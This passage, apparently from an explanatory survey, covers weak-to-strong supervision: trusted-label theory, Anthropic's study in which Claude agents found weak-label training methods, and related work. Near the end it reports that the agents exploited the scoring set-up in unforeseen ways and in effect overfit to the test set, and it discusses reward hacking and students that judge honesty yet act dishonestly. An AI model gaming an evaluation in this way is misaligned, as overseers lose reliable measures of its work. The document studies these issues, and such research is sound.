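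The remaining difficulty is distortion. For a supervisor who manages an analogy only half the time, the formula gives a plausible 0.4 instead of 1. The opposite distortion is easier to catch, because a supervisor who put an analogy in every answer would produce a refined share of 0.4, and the formula would give an impossible 1.4.

If the concept is a style, the supervisor could write the practice answers herself. She could write 200 answers in which she tries to use analogies and 200 in which she tries to explain things plainly, and the researchers would refine both sets. This would measure her actual habits, including any distortion, without requiring any correct answers. If the researchers used the strong model's probabilities instead of sampled labels, uncertainty in the matrix would add an error of only about 0.04 to $t$. If the concept is a method of reasoning, she may not know which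 method is right or be able to follow it on purpose, so someone else would have to supply answers whose concept is known.

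## How many trusted labels would settle what weak labels leave open?

A supervisor who doesn't know which method is right needs at least a few answers from someone who does. These *trusted labels* are expensive, and on the hardest tasks they may hardly exist. Li and Cai calculate how many a developer would need in a simplified setting, where several weak supervisors label the same questions and one linear student learns from a weighted average of their labels. The number can be small because it depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student. However, the developer can use these trusted labels only to find the best way to combine the weak ones, and even the best combination may leave the student well short of its ceiling.

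### The errors that reach the student

The student in the main case finds the best fit among a fixed set of linear functions. Let $e_j$ be supervisor $j$'s error on each question, $Pe_j$ the part of it that the student inherits, and $w_j$ her weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{student's error} = A + \Big\| \sum_j w_j\, Pe_j \Big\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average square over all questions and $A$ is the ceiling error. With one supervisor, this is the earlier formula $A + I$. With several, the inherited parts can cancel.

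In the building example, where the jobs took 10, 20 and 30 days, labels of 12, 19 and 32 led a straight-line student to overestimate every job by a day. A second supervisor might write 9, 19 and 29, and her student would underestimate every job by a day. Averaging the two supervisors' labels with equal weights gives 10.5, 19 and 30.5, and the straight line that best fits these averages predicts all three times correctly.

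A developer who wanted the most accurate labels would instead give the first supervisor a weight of 1/3. This produces labels of 10, 19 and 30, with an average squared error of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the equal mix. But the student trained on these more accurate labels underestimates every job by a third of a day.

Li and Cai prove that this loss has no upper limit in relative terms. For any factor k, there are two supervisors for whom the most accurate mix of labels leaves the student's error k times as far above its ceiling error as the best mix would. In one simulation with structured errors, the correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was only 0.34. All the experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how often such losses occur with real supervisors.

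### Two worlds with the same weak labels

To find the best weights, a developer has to know the errors, and therefore the correct answers. Li and Cai show with a small example that unlimited unlabelled data cannot replace them. Each question has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors' labels are

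$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The correct answer to every question is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in the "plus" world and $-(\tfrac12 u + v)$ in the "minus" world. The questions, the weak labels and any student trained on those labels are the same in both worlds, but the right decisions are opposite.

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of her student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
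| Gain from training on her labels | −1 | 3 |
| Gain from training on supervisor 2's labels | 3 | −1 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Ceiling error | 1 | 1 |

These errors give supervisor 1's student a PGR of about −0.44 in the plus world and 0.29 in the minus world. A rule that uses no trusted labels must behave the same way in both. If it outputs "training on her labels helps" with probability $p$ and "it does not help" otherwise, it is wrong with probability $p$ in the plus world and $1-p$ in the minus world. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in the worse world the rule does no better than a coin toss.

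Not knowing which world is the true one matters less when choosing the weights. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, which is 0.25 above the best possible. No rule without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Using the other world's best weights gives an error of 3.

Only a little information is missing. Let $q$ be a supervisor's label minus her student's answer, in other words the part the student did not absorb. For this kind of student,

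$$\text{gain} = \text{average of } q^2 - 2 \times \text{average of } (\text{correct answer} \times q)$$

A developer can compute the first average from unlabelled data. For supervisor 1, $q$ is $v$, so the first average is 1 and the second is 1 or −1, which gives the gains in the table. The best weights depend on a different unknown average, that of the correct answer times the difference between the two students' answers, so settling one decision may not settle the other. For example, if the student can represent the correct answers, the gain equals the misfit and can be computed without trusted labels, but the best weights may still be unknown.

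Language models produce similar ambiguities. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that labels data without human help by searching for labels that fit together according to the model. One experiment used pairs of generated poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems could reveal this preference.

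In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on political statements that a model could sort by truth or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, which was more prominent to the model, even when the prompt specified truth. Combining label-free training with correct labels for an easier task helped only partly. Trusted labels for easy questions may therefore not settle what a model should do on hard ones.

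### What knowledge of the supervisors' training can settle

Sometimes a developer knows exactly how the supervisors learned. If a supervisor is a least-squares fit to the correct answers on known features, its labels reveal the part of those answers that the features can express. With several supervisors, only patterns that none of them could detect remain hidden.

Li and Cai define a supervisor's *leakage* as the part of her student's answers that lies in these hidden directions. For supervisors of this kind, known training rules determine every gain exactly when all the leakages are zero. They determine the best weights exactly when all the leakages are equal, because the unknown part then affects every student in the same way.

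Even with labels from two perfectly trained supervisors and the exact error of each, we can be unable to tell whether training a student on those labels helps. Suppose one supervisor can use only $u$ and the other only $v$, and the correct answers are either $u + v + 2z$ or $u + v - 2z$. Their labels are then $u$ and $v$, and each supervisor has an error of 5 in either case. The student has a single feature, proportional to $u - v + 2z$, so learning about $u$ also changes how it responds to $z$. When trained on the first supervisor's labels, the student has an error of 4.83 if the correct answers are $u + v + 2z$, which is better than its supervisor, but 7.5 if they are $u + v - 2z$, which is worse.

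A statistical assumption can replace known training rules. Suppose there are at least three supervisors, each label is a multiple of the correct answer plus an error, and each supervisor's error is uncorrelated with the answers of students trained by the other supervisors. The products of labels and student answers then determine everything needed to choose the weights except the overall scale, because doubling every correct answer and halving every multiple would leave the labels unchanged. This resembles the way three independent marks identify a mixture of two concepts. Ordinary tests of whether the supervisors' errors are independent would not be enough, because the condition concerns the errors after they pass through the student.

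### The cost in trusted labels

The developer draws $n$ questions at random from the task and obtains a trusted label for each. For each pair of students, she averages the label times the difference between their answers, then uses these averages to choose the weights. Li and Cai prove that, on average, the resulting student's error exceeds that of the best mix by at most

$$\frac{\tau^2\, d}{n}$$

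Here $\tau^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared distance between a trusted label and a starting guess, so it covers both noise and what the guess fails to explain. The number of unresolved directions, $d$, is at most $m-1$ with $m$ supervisors, and known training rules can reduce it, sometimes to a fraction. Li and Cai also prove that no other way of choosing the weights can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor and the difference between $\tau^2$ and the noise alone.

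With five supervisors and $\tau^2 = 1$, 400 trusted labels bring the expected excess error down to 0.01 or less, whether the student has a thousand features or a million. Training the student on trusted labels alone takes at least 100,000 labels to reach the same excess error if the correct answers have an effective dimension of 1,000 in the student's features and the label noise has a variance of 1.

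But the 400 labels only get the student close to the best mix, while the 100,000 get it close to the ceiling. In the two-worlds example, the best mix has an error of 2 and the ceiling is 1, and no number of trusted labels used to choose weights would change that. If the best mix of five supervisors is 0.1 above the ceiling, a developer with more than roughly 10,000 trusted labels would do better to train on them directly than to use them only to choose weights. Li and Cai don't analyse methods that use them for both.

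Judging whether training helps at all has a separate label requirement, which grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. In a simulation, getting every verdict right with 90% probability took 100 to 110 labels for 2 to 256 identical cases. For independent cases, the number rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

Random sampling can miss rare kinds of question. If one question in a thousand is of a certain kind, a random sample of 400 labelled questions has a 67% chance of including none of that kind. The trusted labels must also be right on average. If the experts share a false belief, the calculation counts that belief as part of the correct answer.

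### Where the idealised procedure gets this information

Somerstep and colleagues' idealised procedure needs no trusted labels, because its assumptions supply the missing information. In the two-worlds example, suppose the strong model has one concept that gives the answer $\tfrac12 u + v$ and another that gives its negative, and only supervisor 1 is available. Her labels have a squared distance of 3.25 from the first concept and 11.25 from the second, so the matching step selects the first. The resulting answers are exactly right in the plus world, but in the minus world they all have the wrong sign and the average squared error is 5.

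The matching condition rules out the minus world by assumption. That assumption is often reasonable, but we cannot confirm it from her labels, and supervisor 2's labels would have led to the opposite choice. If these two worlds are the only possibilities, one error-free trusted label would decide between them. A single trusted label would also reveal the mistake in the earlier case of severe distortion, where the target was all analogies and the procedure chose plain explanations.

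Trusted labels could replace weak labels in estimating the concept weights. Li and Cai's bound holds for mixtures of any fixed set of answers, so it should apply to the strong model's average answers under each of $K$ concepts. With 11 concepts and 1,000 trusted labels, the expected excess error would be at most 1% of $\tau^2$. This assumes that the weights are the same for every question, and a researcher would still have to find the concepts first.

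### How far a linear result reaches

The theorems apply when error is measured as squared error and the student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels. A linear layer trained on top of a frozen language model qualifies if the developer uses the same training settings for every set of labels. A fully fine-tuned model generally doesn't qualify, unless its parameters stay so close to their starting values that its output changes almost linearly with them.

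Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, encourage fine-tuning to stay close to linear by penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters. They prove an upper limit on the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but this limit grows with training time, and too strong a penalty makes the fine-tuned model worse. They also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning was not always close to linear, while *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites others that support the approximation for pretrained language models. The approximation is probably reasonable for light fine-tuning and doubtful for long reinforcement learning runs.

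The simple formula doesn't always hold, even for linear training. Suppose the correct label is 1 and the learner halves every label. It answers 0.5 when trained on the correct label but 1 when trained on a weak label of 2, so the supervisor that exaggerates produces a better student than correct labels would. Li and Cai's general formula has an extra term for this effect, and leaving it out can reverse the conclusion about whether a supervisor helps.

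The ambiguity remains when training is nonlinear, although its consequences depend on the student. The bound on the number of trusted labels requires the candidate answers to mix linearly. A developer can still meet this requirement by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each supervisor and averaging the copies' predictions. She then has to run several models instead of one, and the guarantee still covers only squared error.

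### Experiments that combine trusted and weak labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak label from Qwen1.5 0.5B. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the best way to split each budget between the two. The table gives the average accuracy on three yes-or-no tasks.

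| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

With a budget of $257, the best mix was roughly 135 correct labels and 1,200 weak ones. Spending the correct labels on the questions where the model was least certain after weak training raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Weak labels lost their value once correct ones were plentiful, as in the linear theory, and this happened sooner for more capable students. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general-knowledge test with about ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, and Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels helped it.

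A few well-chosen trusted labels can have a large effect. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled the better reply in each pair, and people then labelled selected pairs over several rounds. With human labels for 6% of one data set, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On another, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Replacing 6% of the labels can directly correct at most 6% of them, so the reward model probably extended the corrections to similar cases.

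How the two kinds of label are combined also matters. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Where a problem had no trusted answer, they rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, which can entrench mistakes, much as bootstrapping does. In one version, simply adding 3,000 problems without trusted answers to 1,000 with them raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

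The paper's method tracks how often the model's attempts match the trusted answer, or the majority answer for unlabelled problems, during training. It keeps the unlabelled problems whose success rates change similarly to those of the trusted problems. With the same 4,000 problems, it reached 42.6% across six benchmarks, compared with about 39.4% for the 1,000 trusted problems alone and 38.3% for the best label-free method on 45,000. With 4,000 trusted and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it produced a better model than training on all 45,000 trusted answers, so training on more correct labels did not set an upper limit on performance here. These results show how trusted labels can correct a model's own guesses, but the experiments didn't test labels from a weaker supervisor.

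*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also mixes trusted answers with a model's own, but focuses on how to choose which problems get a trusted answer. Li and Cai assume those problems are drawn at random. Careful selection can save trusted labels and cover rare questions, but it would bias the simple averages in Li and Cai's method unless the developer corrected for it.

The filter in *Trust Functions* instead uses trusted labels to learn which weak labels are reliable. For general knowledge and mathematics, its trusted labels came from a different benchmark from the student's training data, while for chess they came from other puzzles in the same collection. Within each row of the table, every training set had the same number of examples. The figures are percentages of test questions solved.

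| Task | Supervisor and student | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess | OLMo 2 1B, OLMo 2 13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the first chess row, the filter's advantage over correct labels came mainly from its choice of puzzles, which were easier than average. The student scored 43.6% when the researchers replaced the weak labels on those puzzles with correct ones. The filter worked on new benchmarks of the same type but was less reliable when moved to a different type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

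A developer who wants a guarantee on the filtered labels also needs trusted labels from the target task. The researchers estimate the share of wrong labels above each trust score and add a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of trusted labels above that score and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the filtered labels are wrong, a developer would need about 150 trusted labels above the chosen score, even if the filter made no mistakes on them.

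Sometimes an expert can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's problem is not the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels and how to combine them with a few ordinary ones. If a question has $K$ options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones, a model with accuracy $a$ picks the excluded option with probability $(1-a)/(K-1)$, so counting how often this happens gives an estimate of $a$. For a model that is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, about 3.5 of these labels are as informative as one ordinary trusted label.

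## How close to the ceiling have practical methods come?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine AI agents had found a method of training on weak labels that reached a PGR of 0.97, almost at the ceiling. Two of the company's researchers had tuned four earlier methods for the same task and reached at most 0.23. However, the agents could get every attempt scored against correct labels, which a real weak supervisor does not have. One of their methods made no clear difference when the company tried it on a production model.

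### The automated study

Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with eight times as many parameters, as the strong model. They used three tasks in which each question had two possible answers. In the chat task, the model picked the better of two replies. In the mathematics and coding tasks, it judged whether a solution or program was correct. Each task had separate training questions for the supervisor and the strong model, and two test sets, only one of which resembled the training questions. In mathematics, the other test set contained problems from the AIME competition.

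The four earlier methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on those the supervisor was confident about, unsupervised elicitation, and critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The researchers also tried the untuned strong model with a highly optimised prompt. Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2.

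The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. A separate server held the correct labels and returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions. The agents worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic reports that in a run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the researchers' score. Imposing a fixed workflow also made their results worse.

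Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Three of them mainly change which examples the student learns from, or how strongly. One (0.75) keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the similarities the strong model finds between examples. Another (0.68) trains first on the supervisor's most confident labels, then on all labels at half the learning rate. The third (0.62) softens the labels of examples from which the student learned little in a trial run. The other two do more to correct the supervisor.

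### The noisy-channel method

A *noisy channel* is a model of how a correct message turns into the one that arrives. Here the message is the correct answer and the supervisor's label is what arrives. The method, which reached 0.78, works as follows:

1. The untuned strong model chooses between the two replies under several prompts, with the replies in both orders. Each time, the program records the *margin*, the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities of the two choices.
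2. For each example, the program notes how confident the supervisor was, the average margin, how much the margins varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. It estimates how often the supervisor says "A" when A is better and when B is better. Both rates depend on the features from step 2, and the program picks the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. It combines these rates with the strong model's opinion by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for each answer.
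5. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then replace the untuned model's opinion, and the program repeats the estimation and the training. It does this twice.

Suppose the strong model puts the chance that A is better at 70%, but the supervisor says B. If the supervisor says B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better, the new probability of A is

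$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.8}\approx 0.54$$

If the supervisor is only guessing on such questions, the probability stays at 0.7.

This method is a form of expectation-maximisation. Like the idealised procedure, it estimates the supervisor's actual habits instead of assuming them. Unlike that procedure, it doesn't have to discover a list of concepts, because its hidden variable is the correct answer, which has two known values. For the matching step, it uses the strong model's predictions to tell which hidden value means "A is better".

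But the method depends heavily on that opinion. Suppose the supervisor says A on 60% of the questions where the strong model puts A at 70%. She may say A 75% of the time when A is better and 25% of the time when B is, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Or she may say A 60% of the time whichever answer is better. Her saying A raises the probability that A is better to 87.5% in the first case, but leaves it at 70% in the second. More labels of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. The method chooses between them by assuming that the supervisor's rates follow a simple formula across different kinds of question, which the weak labels do not guarantee.

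### The consistency-probe method

The method that reached 0.93 starts from a technique called *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which looks for a model's own sense of what is true without using any labels. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. CCS trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to contradictory statements, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The agents built on it like this:

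1. They trained one probe on each layer of the strong model, with the replies in both orders, and kept the probe that met the CCS conditions best.
2. Such a probe separates two groups of statements but cannot show which group is true. They took the version that agreed with most of the weak labels.
3. They resampled the training set. Examples on which the probe and the supervisor agreed appeared often, and the others rarely.
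4. The student trained on this set once, with the weak labels as targets.
5. They then improved the student by trial and error, in what is known as an *evolution strategy*. The program makes a small random change to some of the student's parameters, tries the opposite change as well, and moves towards the one that scores higher.
6. They ran all this from 16 random starting points and averaged the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

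The score in step 5 uses no labels. If $p$ is the student's probability that the first reply shown is better, and $p'$ is the same probability after the replies swap places, the score is the average of

$$\big(1-|p-(1-p')|\big)\times|2p-1|$$

The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 both times, because it is biased towards whatever comes first, scores 0.16.

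A student that is confidently wrong in both orders also scores 0.8, as does one that always prefers the longer reply. The weak labels therefore have to steer the student towards correct judgements before step 5 begins. They determine which way round to read the probe, help select the examples, and serve as targets for one round of training. Much of the 0.93 presumably comes from judgements the strong model could already make.

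### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The better one reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it scored about double the best earlier method. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

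The production test used Claude Sonnet 4 and data on which of two replies was more helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the noisy-channel method, which had reached 0.78. It is therefore still unknown how the method that reached 0.97 would do in production.

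The failure is consistent with the method's dependence on the strong model's preferences. Wen and colleagues found that the untuned model's margins on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they elicited its preferences poorly, since they only had it pick A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they have not tried this.

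### What the 0.97 measures

None of these methods needs correct labels during training, so a weak supervisor could run any of them. But she could not have found them the way the agents did, because their search relied on scores calculated from correct labels. The agents could request as many scores as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

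Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well that method works. If 100 equally good methods each have a true PGR of 0.5, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.63. The PGR of 0.94 in mathematics suggests that such luck explains little of the 0.97. The agents also exploited the scoring set-up in ways nobody had predicted. Some of the patterns they used held in both test sets, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing every discovered method on entirely new data.

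A supervisor could borrow a method that someone else developed on tasks with known answers, but she would have to trust that it carries over to her own tasks. The results so far are 0.94, 0.47 and no measurable gain, and she could not know which to expect.

The strong model's starting point also affects how impressive a PGR of 0.97 is. In the general-knowledge tests in *Trust Functions*, the supervisor scored 52.6%, the untuned student 79.4% and the ceiling 87.0%. Plain training on unfiltered weak labels brought the student to 86.0%, which is also a PGR of 0.97, but the untuned student's score was already equivalent to a PGR of 0.78. On the chat task at Anthropic, neither the optimised prompt nor any of the earlier methods came near the ceiling, so a PGR of 0.97 there represents far more progress.

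### Other practical methods of 2025 and 2026

*Ensembles* combine several weak supervisors. Agrawal and colleagues train up to five small models in turn, and each new one concentrates on the tokens (words or parts of words) that the last one got wrong. When the models write labels together, they combine their probabilities for every token. A model with an error rate of $\epsilon$ has the weight

$$\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} - \log\frac{1-\epsilon_0}{\epsilon_0}$$

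where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate of the small model before any training. A new model therefore counts only if it has learned something.

When an ensemble of Qwen2.5-3B models supervised Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on three question-answering data sets corresponded to PGRs of 0.87, 0.91 and 0.79, compared with 0.51, 0.49 and 0.28 for a single supervisor. Part of the improvement came from the ensemble being a better supervisor than the single model. When the gap is measured from the ensemble's own score instead of the single model's, the student recovered 0.71, 0.81 and 0.53 of it. These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the students also trained on the correct labels used to train the supervisors.

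*Filtering* keeps the weak labels most likely to be right. Shi and colleagues estimate this from how often the supervisor repeats an answer, while trust functions estimate it from the supervisor's activations. *Trust Functions* reports recoveries of 76% to 114% for its filter, but it uses the untuned student's score as the baseline. This choice of baseline makes a large difference in chess, where untuned models score zero under the paper's scoring rules. With OLMo 2 1B supervising OLMo 2 13B, the reported recovery is 76%, but the PGR is 0.50.

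Filtering also improved bootstrapping. In a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each trained on the filtered labels of the one before, the last solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles. A chain without the filter reached 39.1%, and training on correct labels for the same number of puzzles gave 40.0%. The filter tends to select easy puzzles, but this does not by itself explain why it worked with the largest student. That student did slightly worse when trained on a random selection of equally easy puzzles than on puzzles chosen at random regardless of difficulty.

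*Consensus selection* uses agreement between labellers to choose training data. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge each step of an argument about a biology question, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic labellers mark every step. The method sorts the steps into four groups by how far the labellers agree on each step and on the 20 steps most similar to it, then picks training examples so that all four groups are well represented. The trained model chooses the best of eight attempts at each question.

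Training on 100,000 examples selected like this gave an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 64.5% on a type of cell absent from the training data, compared with 64.0% for all 351,000 examples. There are no expert labels for the steps, so the ceiling and PGR can't be calculated. The set-up is also only partly weak-to-strong, because one labeller, Qwen3-32B, is eight times the size of the student and some labellers saw the correct final answer.

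*Debate* gives the supervisor arguments to judge. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) has strong models argue about each question, then trains an ensemble of weak models with the arguments as context. It reports better results on the language tasks from 2023. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines the labels themselves. One strong model answers a programming or logic problem and defends its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The baseline, called consultancy, has no critic.

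Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to show that this holds generally. The critic mainly reduced the number of wrong answers that judges accepted, which matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

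Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further rounds added nothing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses debate while training a model with AI feedback, found the same with an ordinary judge. But when the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, letting the first debater respond to the critic helped. Longer debates may be worthwhile if the supervisor is much weaker than the debaters.

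In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak supervisor critiques the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns from the critiques. This improved a 4-billion-parameter model at scientific reasoning and a 14-billion-parameter model at following instructions. A wrong critique may do less harm than a wrong label, since the strong model can disregard it.

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no supervisor. In the large-scale version of the algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the strong model labels every question, and the algorithm settles contradictions in favour of the more probable answer. It then divides the questions into groups, relabels each group with a copy of the model trained on the other groups, and repeats. Canavan and colleagues note that labels from these methods have matched correct ones for small training sets. *Self-Improvement as Coherence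 Optimization* (2026) proves that searching for the set of labels that is jointly most probable under a pretrained model succeeds if that model already describes the data well.

The methods fail when that condition does not hold. Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features to solutions of GSM8K problems. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, so the 0.93 method may share these weaknesses, but they did not test any weak-to-strong methods.

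The table gives PGRs where the published scores allow it.

| Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best method found by agents (Wen and colleagues) | Best of four earlier methods | 0.97, against 0.23 |
| Ensemble (Agrawal and colleagues) | Single weak supervisor | 0.79 to 0.91, against 0.28 to 0.51 |
| Filtering and relabelling (Shi and colleagues) | All weak labels | 0.90, against 0.51 (GSM8K, DeepSeek models) |
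| Filtering by activations (*Trust Functions*) | Unfiltered weak labels | 1.00, against 0.97 (knowledge, Qwen3 14B); 0.50, against 0.38 (chess, OLMo 2 13B) |
| Consensus selection (Chan and colleagues) | All examples | No ceiling; F1 of 64.5%, against 64.0% |
| Debate (Elasky and colleagues) | Consultancy | No student; judge's score up 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Correct labels | Equal for some small training sets; at most 0.23 on the chat task at Anthropic |

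The same kind of method can match the results of training on correct labels on one task and recover less than a quarter of the gap on another. Results may therefore depend more on the task than on the method, so the rows are not a ranking of methods.

### What a score against the ceiling leaves out

Every PGR is measured on a task with known answers, and the pretraining text probably covers the skills the task requires. Wen and colleagues made sure that a model could not solve their tasks simply by recalling memorised text, but a model can learn a skill from human writing without memorising any answers. A setting like the 2023 image experiment, where the student had seen only unlabelled images in pretraining, would be a more relevant test of the agents' methods.

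Burns and colleagues warned that strong models may also copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's. The consistency probe could make this worse. Suppose most people share a misconception, and the strong model represents both the truth and what people believe. Both stay consistent when the replies are swapped, and the model can be confident about both, so the probe might find either. If it finds the popular belief, its answers will agree with most of a human supervisor's labels, and nothing in the method would reveal the mistake. Trusted labels could reveal it if they include questions that people tend to get wrong.

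Average accuracy can also be high even when the student makes the errors that matter most. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.97 leaves the student 0.6 points below the ceiling, or six questions in a thousand. If those six questions are the ones about programs with a hidden security flaw, the student is useless as a safety check. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks for cases in which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure, which overall accuracy does not show. These cases were most common when the student's confidence varied a lot, so high variation might be a warning sign.

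Accuracy is only part of what developers want from an aligned model. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) separately tests whether fairness, privacy and robustness transfer from a weak model to a strong one. A student could reach the ceiling at judging which reply is more honest and still give dishonest replies itself, because judging replies and writing them are different tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers can measure only proxies for alignment, and that they can misinterpret a proxy without noticing until a misaligned model is in use.

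A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), moved closer to studying behaviour directly by having agents work on ten specific failures instead of on PGR. It acknowledges that its measures are still proxies, and that nobody has checked whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The case for PGR is that accurate judgement is useful even if it is only part of alignment. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge prefers, so it can train away dishonest replies only if the judge recognises them. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields could train agents to evaluate research that is too open-ended to score. Such a method would first have to do well on tasks that have known answers and were not used to develop it. The agents' best method has so far been tested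 on two such tasks.
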